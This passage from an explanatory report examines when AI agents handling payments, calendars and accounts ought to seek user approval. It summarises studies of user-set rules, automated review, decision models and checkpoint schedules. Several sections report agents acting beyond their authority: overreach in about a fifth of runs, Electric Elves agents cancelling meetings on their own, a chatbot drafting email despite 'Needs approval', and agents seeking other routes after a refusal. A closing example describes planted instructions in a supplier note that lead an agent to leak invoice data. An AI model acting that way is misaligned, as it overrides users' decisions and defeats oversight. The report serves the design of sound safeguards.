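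These are best-case results. Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the reference answers, so nothing was missing or wrong, whereas a real user will forget things. The experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do with an incomplete statement, or how many questions it would have to ask to get a complete one.

### From code to money and calendars

Programmers can be somewhat careless because they can often restore what an agent breaks. Version control keeps earlier copies, and Claude Code can undo the agent's direct edits, though Anthropic warns that it can't undo changes that shell commands make to files. An agent can also affect things outside the project. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may leave no trace in the finished code, so a programmer who checks only the code can miss them.

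Still, irreversible actions seem to be rare in the work that agents have mostly done so far. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls for its February study. Almost half came from software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The study's example is an email to a customer, but sending emails is ordinary work for Marta's agent. The experienced programmer's habit of letting the agent run and interrupting when something looks wrong would also work badly for her, because the money from a wrong transfer may be in someone else's account by the time she notices.

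The agent has a rough equivalent of a sandbox in her accounts, where it can write drafts, fill a shopping basket and try out a new schedule in a private calendar without anyone else noticing. A sandbox on a computer can be limited to a folder, but this one covers only some of the actions possible in each account.

The fatigue figures may be too pessimistic for Marta, who has three requests waiting rather than 50. "Pay €480 to the electrician" is also much easier to understand than a shell command, although a forged invoice can make the wrong payment look just as clear. A product has to decide which actions need approval, as well as what each prompt should show her.

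*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) explores that choice by simulating attacks on agents. The simulation assumes that each prompt in a session makes the user more likely to approve the next. A policy that asked only about amounts and new payees let 31% of attacks succeed, and most of those used actions that the policy allowed without a prompt. In one scenario, the attacker split a payment into small pieces, which always worked when there was no limit on the total and never worked when there was one. If Marta lets her agent pay anything under €50 without asking, she also needs a weekly spending limit.

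The result on written scope probably carries over best, since her three instructions are as incomplete as the ones in the experiment. "Pay the electrician's invoice" leaves out which account the money may go to. "Move Thursday's meeting to next week" doesn't specify whether the agent may shift her other appointments to make room. "Close my account" omits the gift-card balance. A fuller version of the second instruction would be "Move only this meeting, to a time when all four of us are free, and leave everything else in my calendar alone."

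Marta probably won't write that much for every errand. The agent could draft the limits itself after reading the invoice and calendars, then ask her to correct them before it acts. It could also find the gift-card balance this way, which neither she nor a checker reading only her instruction would know to ask about.

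## An experiment with rules that users set in advance

Marta's one standing rule looks cautious. The agent must ask before it pays, changes anything other people will see, or deletes anything, and she set the rule when she wasn't tempted or rushed by a particular request. In August 2026 Yan tested whether people who set such rules in advance stop more overreach than people who judge each action as it comes up. The rule-setters stopped less, mainly because most of the rules they chose were like Marta's.

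### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry through an online testing service. After exclusions that Yan had registered in advance, 113 people remained. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day, which ran from the morning's inbox to an airport trip and travel planning in the evening. The day's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

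One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. A second group of 44 had automated review, in which eight actions ran without a prompt and ten needed the participant's decision. A model had sorted these actions before the study. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran without a prompt in this group.

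| Average per person | Approved everything | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the action and the order of events, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approve-everything group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8). This means about 1.4 and 1.0 more overreach actions per person got through in a single day. Because making several comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, Yan also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. Only the first difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.009, against 0.068 for the second). Nearly all the required actions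 went ahead in every group, so the rules group did not make up for the extra overreach by being more helpful.

The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But setting them took about half a minute, and the overall saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. Yan reasonably expects the saving to grow with use, because people set the rules only once. Automated review, however, led to slightly fewer requests than the rules did and needed no setup. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so those who set rules did not feel they were letting more through.

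### What an "ask" rule leaves undecided

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules turned 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions into approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so about 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

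An "ask" rule leaves the decision to the user, so it should not by itself have made the rules group worse at blocking overreach than the approve-everything group, which reviewed each action by hand. The rules group did worse because it approved 67% of the overreach actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the approve-everything group and 46% under automated review. At the 40% rate, the rules group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the approve-everything group did.

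The next table shows three of the seven actions. Its last column, calculated from Yan's counts, also includes the people who had already settled the matter with a rule.

| Share of people for whom the action ran | Approved everything | Automated review | Own rules: people who were asked | Own rules: all 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 57% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 57% |
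| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 49% |

Even people with firm views often didn't turn them into firm rules. Before the day began, participants had answered two sample questions about each kind of action. In 22 cases someone in the rules group gave the same firm answer to both, either "never" or "do it automatically", but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule. Participants also approved some actions they had earlier ruled out. Among the overreach actions that "ask" rules sent back to them, 56 matched something the same person had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons, since $12 insurance is harder to turn down on the way to the airport than when answering a general question about unrequested extras. Yan's data can't show why they changed their minds.

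Automated review failed at the same point. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three of the required ones, but the participants approved almost half of the overreach actions. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead, as the reviewers in coding agents can, no overreach would have run, but the ride to the airport would have been blocked too.

In a real product, an "ask" setting may not guarantee that the agent asks. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in late May and early June. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. A draft does little harm, but the user could not make the chatbot ask every time and could only prevent such actions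 by cutting off the tool.

### How far to trust the comparison

Yan assigned the first participants at random, which left 94 usable sessions but only 16 in the rules group, and then recruited more people for that group alone. Without these later recruits, the rules group does even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than the approve-everything group and 19.0 less than the automated-review group, so they didn't create the result. The original rules group is smaller than expected, since equal odds would have put about 31 of the 94 sessions in it. Perhaps the odds weren't equal, which wouldn't bias the comparison. But if people gave up when they reached the extra setup page, those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable.

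The approval rates are weaker evidence than the totals because they don't compare randomly chosen people. Someone who had set "never" for private data was never asked about the bank transactions, so the 65% leaves out the people most likely to refuse. Ten of the 35 had set that rule, and counting everyone lowers the figure to 49%. For spending, only four people had chosen anything other than "ask", so counting everyone hardly changes the insurance and lounge figures. Selection explains part of the gap for private data and very little of it for purchases.

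Participants in the study had nothing to lose, because the $12 and the private messages were imaginary. People spending their own money might refuse more often in all three groups, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for real accounts. The groups might still rank in the same order, but one simulated day isn't enough to show that they would.

The agent in Yan's scripted day also overstepped unusually often, in seven of 18 actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran real agents 6,864 times on tasks modelled on documented cases, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. A user who sees one such request after a week of sensible ones may be less alert than Yan's participants were. In Zhang and Li's tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that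 didn't. But the user in those tests was a program instructed to refuse anything out of scope. Yan's human participants were much less strict, so asking could well help less with real people.

### Why the rules group said yes more often

The people who set rules in advance answered fewer requests than those who had to approve every action, but they approved more of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Approval fatigue therefore doesn't fit as an explanation.

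The instructions may have affected how often people approved requests. Yan told the automated-review group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so participants had reason to suspect a problem with each request. In the rules group, a request appeared because the participant's own rules required it. That could explain the difference between those two groups, but the approve-everything group had no such reason for suspicion and approved the least. Setting rules may also have made people feel protected, so that later requests seemed already checked. Yan's experiment can't test this because the conditions differed in several ways at once, including when people decided and how much each decision covered.

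The categories may also have been too broad for a firm answer. Three of the four contained both required and overreach actions. A rule of "never spend", for example, would have blocked the required airport ride, while "always spend" would have allowed the lounge pass, which was overreach. "Ask" was a sensible choice for these categories. In the fourth, private information, every action was overreach, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They couldn't know which actions would come up that day, and may have imagined cases in which they would want the assistant to look something up.

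Other studies suggest that people are more willing to give lasting answers when the question is specific. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people whether an assistant could share particular items of data for particular tasks. On average, participants answered "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%. Together, these answers settled 44.5% of decisions, more than twice the share that Yan's participants settled. In finance, the figures were 22.2% and 16.9%. The researchers told participants that they were training the assistant, which may have encouraged lasting answers.

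*Options, Not Clicks* compared broad and narrow rules with 16 people who used both. One interface let them always allow a whole tool. The other, called ConLeash, let them always allow it within limits, such as searching one folder or sending certain files to one recipient. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with the narrow rules and 13.3% with the broad ones. The sample is tiny, but the result supports the idea that Yan's categories pushed people towards "ask", though it doesn't explain why those people then approved so much.

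Another possible explanation is that many people didn't mind the overreach. In the approve-everything group, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which a good human assistant might well have made unprompted. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a similar tolerance. Three computer-science students judged pairs of situations in which the proposed action stayed the same and only the request changed. In one pair, the user either asked the agent to move a meeting or asked it only to look for conflicts and report back. In 8 of the 12 cases where nobody had requested the action, a majority of the students still said the agent should go ahead. The ten AI models in the study were far stricter, and their willingness to act fell by at least 78 percentage points when the action wasn't requested. Three students are too few to represent users in general, but an action can clearly go beyond the request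 without being unwanted.

That is a stronger objection to the word "protection" than to the comparison between the groups. Without the airport call, 55% of the remaining overreach actions still ran in the rules group, compared with 32% in the approve-everything group. Approval also doesn't always mean that a user has thought about an action and wants it. When people in the study by Wu and colleagues wrongly believed that an assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time, so users are likely to approve an optional step if an agent presents it as part of the job. At the end of the session, Yan showed participants everything that had run and asked whether each action was "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The paper doesn't report the answers, which would have been the best evidence of whether participants wanted those actions.

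### Sorting tools by consequence

A rule about deleting things works only if the software knows which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to a category by hand. A real product would have to sort thousands of tools from many companies, and a tool's name often doesn't make clear what it does.

Yan tried giving this job to a language model, which read each tool's name, description and list of inputs and labelled the tool's consequences in plain terms. Three people had independently labelled the same 120 tools. The model matched their main label for 90.0% of the tools and their full set of labels for 72.5%. On the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the full match was 69.0%. Searching for words such as "delete" gave a full match for 43.3% of the 120 tools, and using the broad read, write and admin permissions typical of account logins gave a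 full match for 16.7%.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. These rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced the misses to 11%, and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped little because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

Under a "never" rule, the agent can use a missed tool again and again. A 14% miss rate is therefore more serious here than in a spam filter, where it might be tolerable because each miss lets through one unwanted email. Salerno and colleagues note that agents look for another route after a refusal, so blocking most routes isn't enough. If an agent has five tools that can delete files, and each has an independent 14% chance of a wrong label, the chance that at least one stays available is about 53%.

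The labels weren't stable either. When Yan had the model sort ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, so the same rule could block a tool on one run and allow it on another. Yan also tested only honest descriptions, but someone could write a misleading one to get a harmful tool past the rules. And a label for a whole tool, like an entry in OpenClaw's old list of approved programs, covers both harmless and dangerous uses.

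Yan concludes that this kind of sorting should support fixed enforcement code, not replace it. Such code gives the same answer every time and doesn't depend on how a model reads a description. Michael and Roesner found it in 12 of the 21 research proposals they surveyed, counting systems that ask the user to make each decision. Commercial agents mostly asked the user frequent questions or used a model as the reviewer.

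### Limits worth setting in advance

The 16 "never" rules in Yan's study stopped 31 overreach actions without anyone having to pay attention at the time, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's goals required. The ten rules for private information blocked 20 overreach actions and no required ones. The other six blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones, and the three people who had banned all spending lost their airport ride.

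A flat ban does little harm when the agent has no legitimate reason to take that kind of action. Otherwise, the ban has to be narrower so that it doesn't block legitimate actions too. In a second part of the ConLeash study, the 16 participants wrote 48 hard limits in their own words, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone, and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three were too vague to turn into rules, such as "don't touch my photos". A model translates each limit into a rule, which fixed code then applies, so a product of this kind should show the user the translated rule before relying on it.

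Clear rules help the agent's own model too. Pochampally gave three models written policies on when to act and when to ask. They were 97.3% to 100% accurate, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. The test cases were short and artificial, however. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) records incidents from longer use in which agents didn't follow rules set before they started, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

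Few customers may set a hard limit if they can skip the step, whereas Yan's participants had to choose their rules before they could continue. Online gambling offers a comparison that involves real money. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% used a voluntary deposit limit. Among heavy gamblers, those who set one reduced their spending more than those who didn't, although they may have been trying to cut down anyway. Gambling differs from using an agent, but the low uptake suggests that a product should start with sensible limits and let people change them.

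Yan also proposes showing users, before they choose "ask", which actions would need their approval and how often. Marta might then replace part of her rule with firmer rules. She could let the agent pay her phone bill whenever the bill is under €40 and the payment goes to the usual account. She could also forbid it to open the folder with her medical letters and cap its payments at €600 a week, a limit that a payment system could enforce even if the agent product failed.

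None of this would settle the three requests she has waiting. The electrician's €480 is under the cap, but she can't use a rule she wrote last month to check whether the account number on the invoice is genuine. If the number is fake, the cap would only limit how much she loses.

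## Two models of when to ask: a calendar assistant and a multi-step agent

Marta's standing rule treats every payment alike, so her agent has to ask about €3 for parking as well as the €480 invoice. A decision model can distinguish between payments by weighing the risk of a mistake against the burden of interrupting her. In the simplest version, the expected-loss rule, the agent asks when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from interrupting her.

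Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of ordering the wrong thing, and interrupting its user takes time and attention worth $0.50. If a mistake would lose her $40, the expected loss is 0.02 × $40 = $0.80, so the agent should ask. If it would lose her only $5, the expected loss is $0.10 and the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is a $25 mistake, where the expected loss equals the $0.50 interruption.

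### Where the rule comes from

The rule simplifies a model from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked on top of Outlook's email and calendar. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

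Each of these options has one value if the user wants the help and another if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she wants it, then:

expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. An unwanted action is usually worse than an unwanted question, but a wanted action is better than a question about it. The best choice is therefore to do nothing when p is low, ask when it is in the middle and act when it is high. The thresholds depend on the situation. For instance, an unwanted window is more of a nuisance when the user is concentrating on something else, so p should be higher before the program opens one.

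The expected-loss rule follows if we assume that a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c and always gets the right answer. Acting then costs (1 − p) × L on average, while asking costs c. With a $40 loss and a $0.50 interruption, the agent has to be at least 98.75% sure before it acts alone. If leaving a wanted job undone would cost the user $10, doing nothing costs p × $10 on average. That is less than $0.50 whenever p is under 5%, so the agent should then do nothing rather than ask.

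LookOut's mistakes did little harm, because a wrong guess left an appointment form on the screen for the user to correct or close. When a larger sum is at stake, even a small chance of error justifies asking. If interrupting Marta costs €0.50, her agent should ask about the €480 invoice whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.1%, or one in 960. No agent can estimate its own reliability that precisely for a payee it has never paid before, so it should just ask.

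The rule also assumes that the user's answer is right. If she noticed only half of the mistakes, asking about the $40 purchase would save $0.40 on average, less than the interruption costs.

A small expected loss doesn't give an agent permission to act either. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to agents built on language models, but rules out any external action when authorisation is unknown, although the agent may still ask for it. The €3 parking payment therefore needs Marta's approval, even if the expected loss is a few cents. She could use the comparison herself to decide which payments to exempt from approval.

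### Electric Elves and the five-minute time-out

If the user ignored a question from LookOut, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This was reasonable because nobody else was waiting for the answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute faced a harder version of the problem around 2000, when they gave their own research group a set of agents called Electric Elves.

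*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a group whose members each had an agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch, and it reached its user through a workstation, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. Friday could ask, but if the user didn't reply, the other people in the meeting room were left waiting.

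The early version learned from examples. Friday asked users what they wanted done and whether it could make such decisions alone in future, then derived general rules from their answers. When the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday decided for itself after five minutes without a reply. This worked better at first, but once the agents were running around the clock there were some dramatic failures:

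- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too broad a rule from its examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after another time-out and another overly broad rule.

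With a fixed time-out, the agent takes over the decision regardless of how well it can decide or how much harm a mistake would do. Five minutes of silence did not show whether Pynadath wanted the weekly meeting cancelled. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned each time, but the rule did not take earlier postponements into account.

### What an answer is worth and how long it takes

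Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with a model of four things: how good the user's decision would be compared with the agent's, how likely a reply is by a given time, how much waiting costs everyone else, and how much it costs to postpone the deadline. The value of any plan then follows from these. If the agent asks, waits until time T and then decides alone, the expected value is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [U − W(t)] dt + [1 − P(T)] × [A − W(T)]

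Here U is the value of the user's decision, A the value of the agent's, and W(t) the cost of having waited until time t. The function p(t) describes when replies tend to arrive, and P(T) is the chance of one by time T. The first part of the formula covers all the cases in which the user replies in time, and the second covers the case in which she doesn't. (In the full model, U and A can also change over time.)

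In a simple model, a pending reply is equally likely to arrive in any minute, however long the agent has already waited. Reply times then follow an exponential distribution, and if they average m minutes, the chance of a reply within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/m). With an average of 30 minutes, extending the deadline from 45 to 60 minutes raises the share of replies that arrive in time from 78% to 86%.

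The 30-minute average is only an illustration. Scerri and colleagues put the average at five minutes for a user at a workstation, an hour for a user with a Palm, and about two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. The extra 15 minutes matter much more in some cases than in others.

| Average reply time | Answered within 45 minutes | Answered within 60 minutes | Gain from postponing |
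|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100.0% | 100.0% | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 77.7% | 86.5% | 8.8 points |
| 1 hour | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| 2 days | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.5 points |

Whether postponing is worthwhile depends on how much it inconveniences other people. Suppose the agent's decisions are on average $40 worse than the user's. If the user takes 30 minutes on average to reply, planning a 15-minute postponement from the start cuts the chance that the agent has to decide by 8.8 percentage points, which is worth about $3.50. That could justify delaying a meeting with two colleagues who don't mind, but not a lecture to a full hall.

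After 45 minutes without a reply, the same postponement looks far more valuable. Under the exponential assumption, the chance of a reply in the next 15 minutes is 39%, which is worth almost $16. But the assumption is least believable here, because someone who hasn't answered for 45 minutes may well have switched off her phone. Friday partly allowed for this by tracking its user's location and changing its plan when she moved.

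Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of several plans for different meetings. The units are arbitrary, and higher is better.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
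| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking the user roughly doubles or triples the value when she is in the office. It adds nothing for a large meeting when she is away, because she probably won't reply before the delay does too much harm. Postponing the meeting after asking makes hardly any difference when she is in the office and makes things worse elsewhere. Waiting indefinitely scored far below zero in every case, but the size of those scores (−2 × 10¹⁷ in one) is unrealistic for any meeting, because the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially.

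The final version of Friday used a planning method called a Markov decision process, which works out the best action for every situation the agent might reach. Each meeting had 2,800 such situations. Each further postponement of a meeting carried a larger penalty than the last, and a fourth was effectively forbidden. Users could also set firm limits on what their agents did. Some barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others barred them from deciding alone in certain situations, such as when the user was in the office and certain to answer.

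Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, and the agent usually made at least half of those delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the four failures never recurred, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, because the researchers were judging their own system and didn't compare it with another one over the same period. Some users had also adapted to their agents, arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and delay the meeting. *Electric Elves*, a 2008 retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, lists privacy, office social norms and how much to let the agents decide among the project's lessons.

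### When no answer comes

Friday had to decide eventually, because leaving people waiting in a meeting room was a bad outcome. Marta's agent can usually wait. If she doesn't answer, the electrician gets his money later and the shop account stays open another week. Her agent also lacks Friday's permission to decide when its user is silent.

The agent should wait when delay does little harm. Scerri and colleagues show that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the user indefinitely, because its situation never changes. The shop account fits this description because nothing gets worse while the request is pending, so the agent never has a reason to close the account without the user's approval.

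Putting off a decision makes sense when waiting does little harm and is likely to produce an answer. But the delay can require approval too. The agent could ask the electrician for three more days, or put a provisional meeting in all four calendars, but other people would see both, and Marta's rule requires it to ask her first. It can hold Tuesday at 10:00 in her own calendar without asking, provided nobody else can see the entry. An agent might also choose a hotel rate with free cancellation, though it would need permission to book.

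Acting without an answer is reasonable only if the user has already permitted it. She could tell the agent, "If I haven't replied by five, move the meeting to Tuesday." At five, the agent would be following an instruction, not interpreting her silence. She still decides on any action she has reserved for herself, however confident the agent is and whatever problems waiting may cause.

That matters most when a request is urgent. In the experiments with Friday, a higher penalty for waiting led the agent to act alone more often, even though its own decisions were poor. Acting alone may be the least bad choice when someone is late for a meeting, but if the agent did this with payments, a forger could easily avoid the approval by writing "final notice, pay today" on the invoice. When a deadline comes from the invoice, the agent should send Marta a more prominent request and still wait for her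 answer.

The agent should drop an action when the reason for it no longer applies. If Marta hasn't answered by Thursday morning, moving Thursday's meeting may be pointless, so the agent should withdraw the request and tell her the meeting is going ahead as planned. Otherwise, she could tap the old "Approve" button that afternoon and send three confusing notices.

Current programs treat silence more cautiously than the early Friday did. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions in the software that runs agents, Joshi (2026) reports that an unanswered request expires or stays pending, sometimes with one reminder. The agent doesn't go ahead in any of these cases. A late approval can also be out of date. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, checks an approved action again under the current rules and circumstances before running it. If a colleague's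 Tuesday has filled up since the agent asked Marta for approval, the agent should come back to her with a new time.

Marta might also answer sooner if her agent asked sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for a missing detail, ask about it, or do work that doesn't depend on it, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask earlier, because the person can reply while the agent works. In 864 synthetic cases, the paper's method for coordinating the agents reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

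Their questions are requests for information, though, and an agent can't find Marta's approval by searching her old emails. When only the person can answer the remaining questions and there is no other work left, their model has the agent start with the question where delay would do the most harm. Of Marta's three requests, that is probably the meeting, since the hours when all four people are free will fill up. The invoice comes next, or first if it is due today, and the shop account can wait.

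### Checking a task with many steps

Horvitz's model and Friday's model each deal with one decision at a time. In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so it also matters when the user checks the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people use three agent products for jobs such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In their study, checking means inspecting work the agent has already done, not responding to an approval request.

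Most participants followed the same cycle of confirming the result, diagnosing any error and correcting it. Suppose a user asked for a hotel from 4 July, but the agent clicked on 9 July. She checks the result and sees the wrong date, then goes through the agent's steps from the beginning until she finds the wrong click. She tells the agent which date to choose, and it redoes that step and everything after it. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, though one of them said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

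Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j, the time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that every step since the last check is right. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task under the best schedule. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first error could have occurred, and F(m) is the chance that it occurred there. If it did, the user spends D(m) finding the error and K explaining the correction, the agent takes R(m, j) to redo steps m to j, and the process continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. A program can work backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total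 time.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing a ten-step task without an error. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues assumed that a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting each step during diagnosis takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes the agent 10 seconds. With those times, the formula gives the following averages for this task. These averages exclude the first run, which takes 100 seconds on any schedule, and the time spent explaining corrections, which the user has to do for each error no matter when she finds it.

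| When the user checks | Expected time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|
| After every step | 112 seconds |
| After step 5 and at the end | 45 seconds |
| Only at the end | 52 seconds |

With a single check at the end, the first round takes 10 seconds for the check, about 6 for diagnosis and 24 for redoing work, averaged over runs with and without mistakes. Later rounds add 12 seconds, because the agent can also make mistakes in the repeated steps. Adding a check halfway through catches early errors before the agent builds on them, which saves more time than the extra interruption takes. But the saving is less than 5% of the total time once the 100 seconds for the first run are included.

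### The test with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with the checkpoints the model chose. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the researchers set the model's reliability per step at 87.5%, 91% and 93%.

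The model's checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred them, seven preferred to check only at the end and two had no preference. People spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to consider. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

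The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because it appears to come from the 144 pairs of runs in which the researchers had planted an error. At the reliabilities they gave the model, roughly a third of runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only add time to those runs. A better agent would have even more error-free runs. The preference for intermediate checks may also be weaker among people who have watched an agent succeed 20 times in a row.

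The model assumes that a task has a clearly right result and that the user recognises an error when she checks. But even in the small first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. Two of those involved hotel bookings, where it wasn't obvious what counted as wrong. One hotel was slightly too expensive but had better transport connections.

Participants also judged tasks by their importance, which isn't a factor in the model. One wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. The agents often failed at shopping, so the model prescribed more checks there than people expected. Both approaches make sense, because the model minimises the time lost to errors, while the participant was presumably thinking about how bad an error would be.

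### Steps that nobody can redo

Zhou and colleagues' formula includes the time needed to redo a step, but it has no way to represent a step that can't be redone. Suppose that paying Marta's electrician takes ten steps, from finding the email to sending the money, and that her agent has the same 95% reliability as before. The schedule with the lowest expected time has checks after steps 5 and 10, and the money has gone by the second check. The formula counts a wrong transfer as a few seconds of diagnosis and another ten seconds to repeat the step, but if the money went to a forger, Marta may need the forger's consent to get her €480 back.

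A more reliable agent makes the problem worse. When Zhou and colleagues raised the reliability to 99% per step in a 16-step simulation, the best schedule shrank to a single check at the end. That is sensible for editing a photograph, but when a task includes a payment, the only check would come after the payment, the step that most needed one.

The remedy is to always check immediately before the irreversible step, whatever the schedule recommends, and use the model to place the other checks. In the example, checking after steps 5, 9 and 10 raises the expected time from 45 to 52 seconds. The expected-loss rule justifies the extra seven seconds. The chance of at least one error in steps 6 to 9 is about 19%. Even if only one such error in 100 would send the money to the wrong place, the expected loss is about €0.89, more than the €0.50 cost of an interruption.

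Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and they propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as future work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as making a purchase, deleting a file or sending an email. Users can give this approval in advance through a standing rule, such as one for Marta's phone bill, so the agent need not ask before every email.

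The rest of her three errands fits Zhou and colleagues' model quite well. If the agent misreads one of the four calendars or opens the wrong help page at the shop, it can try again and no harm is done. It could do all of that without a check, or with one check halfway through if it often makes mistakes.

The software has to identify the irreversible step to put the fixed check in the right place. This is easy when the agent pays through a bank's programming interface, where sending money is a separate command, but harder when the agent clicks through a website as a person would. A button labelled "Continue" may open another form on one site and place the order on another, so an agent that clicks it to find out may place the order before asking for approval.

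## An experiment comparing four approval screens

An agent is checking a company's supplier invoices, and its user has said the outside auditor should receive "summary totals only". The agent opens a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Even a check immediately before the irreversible step of sending won't help unless the user learns what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

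Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They call it a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action the user permits completes something the user has forbidden. They designed an approval screen to expose such failures and compared it with three plainer ones.

### Harm that no single step shows

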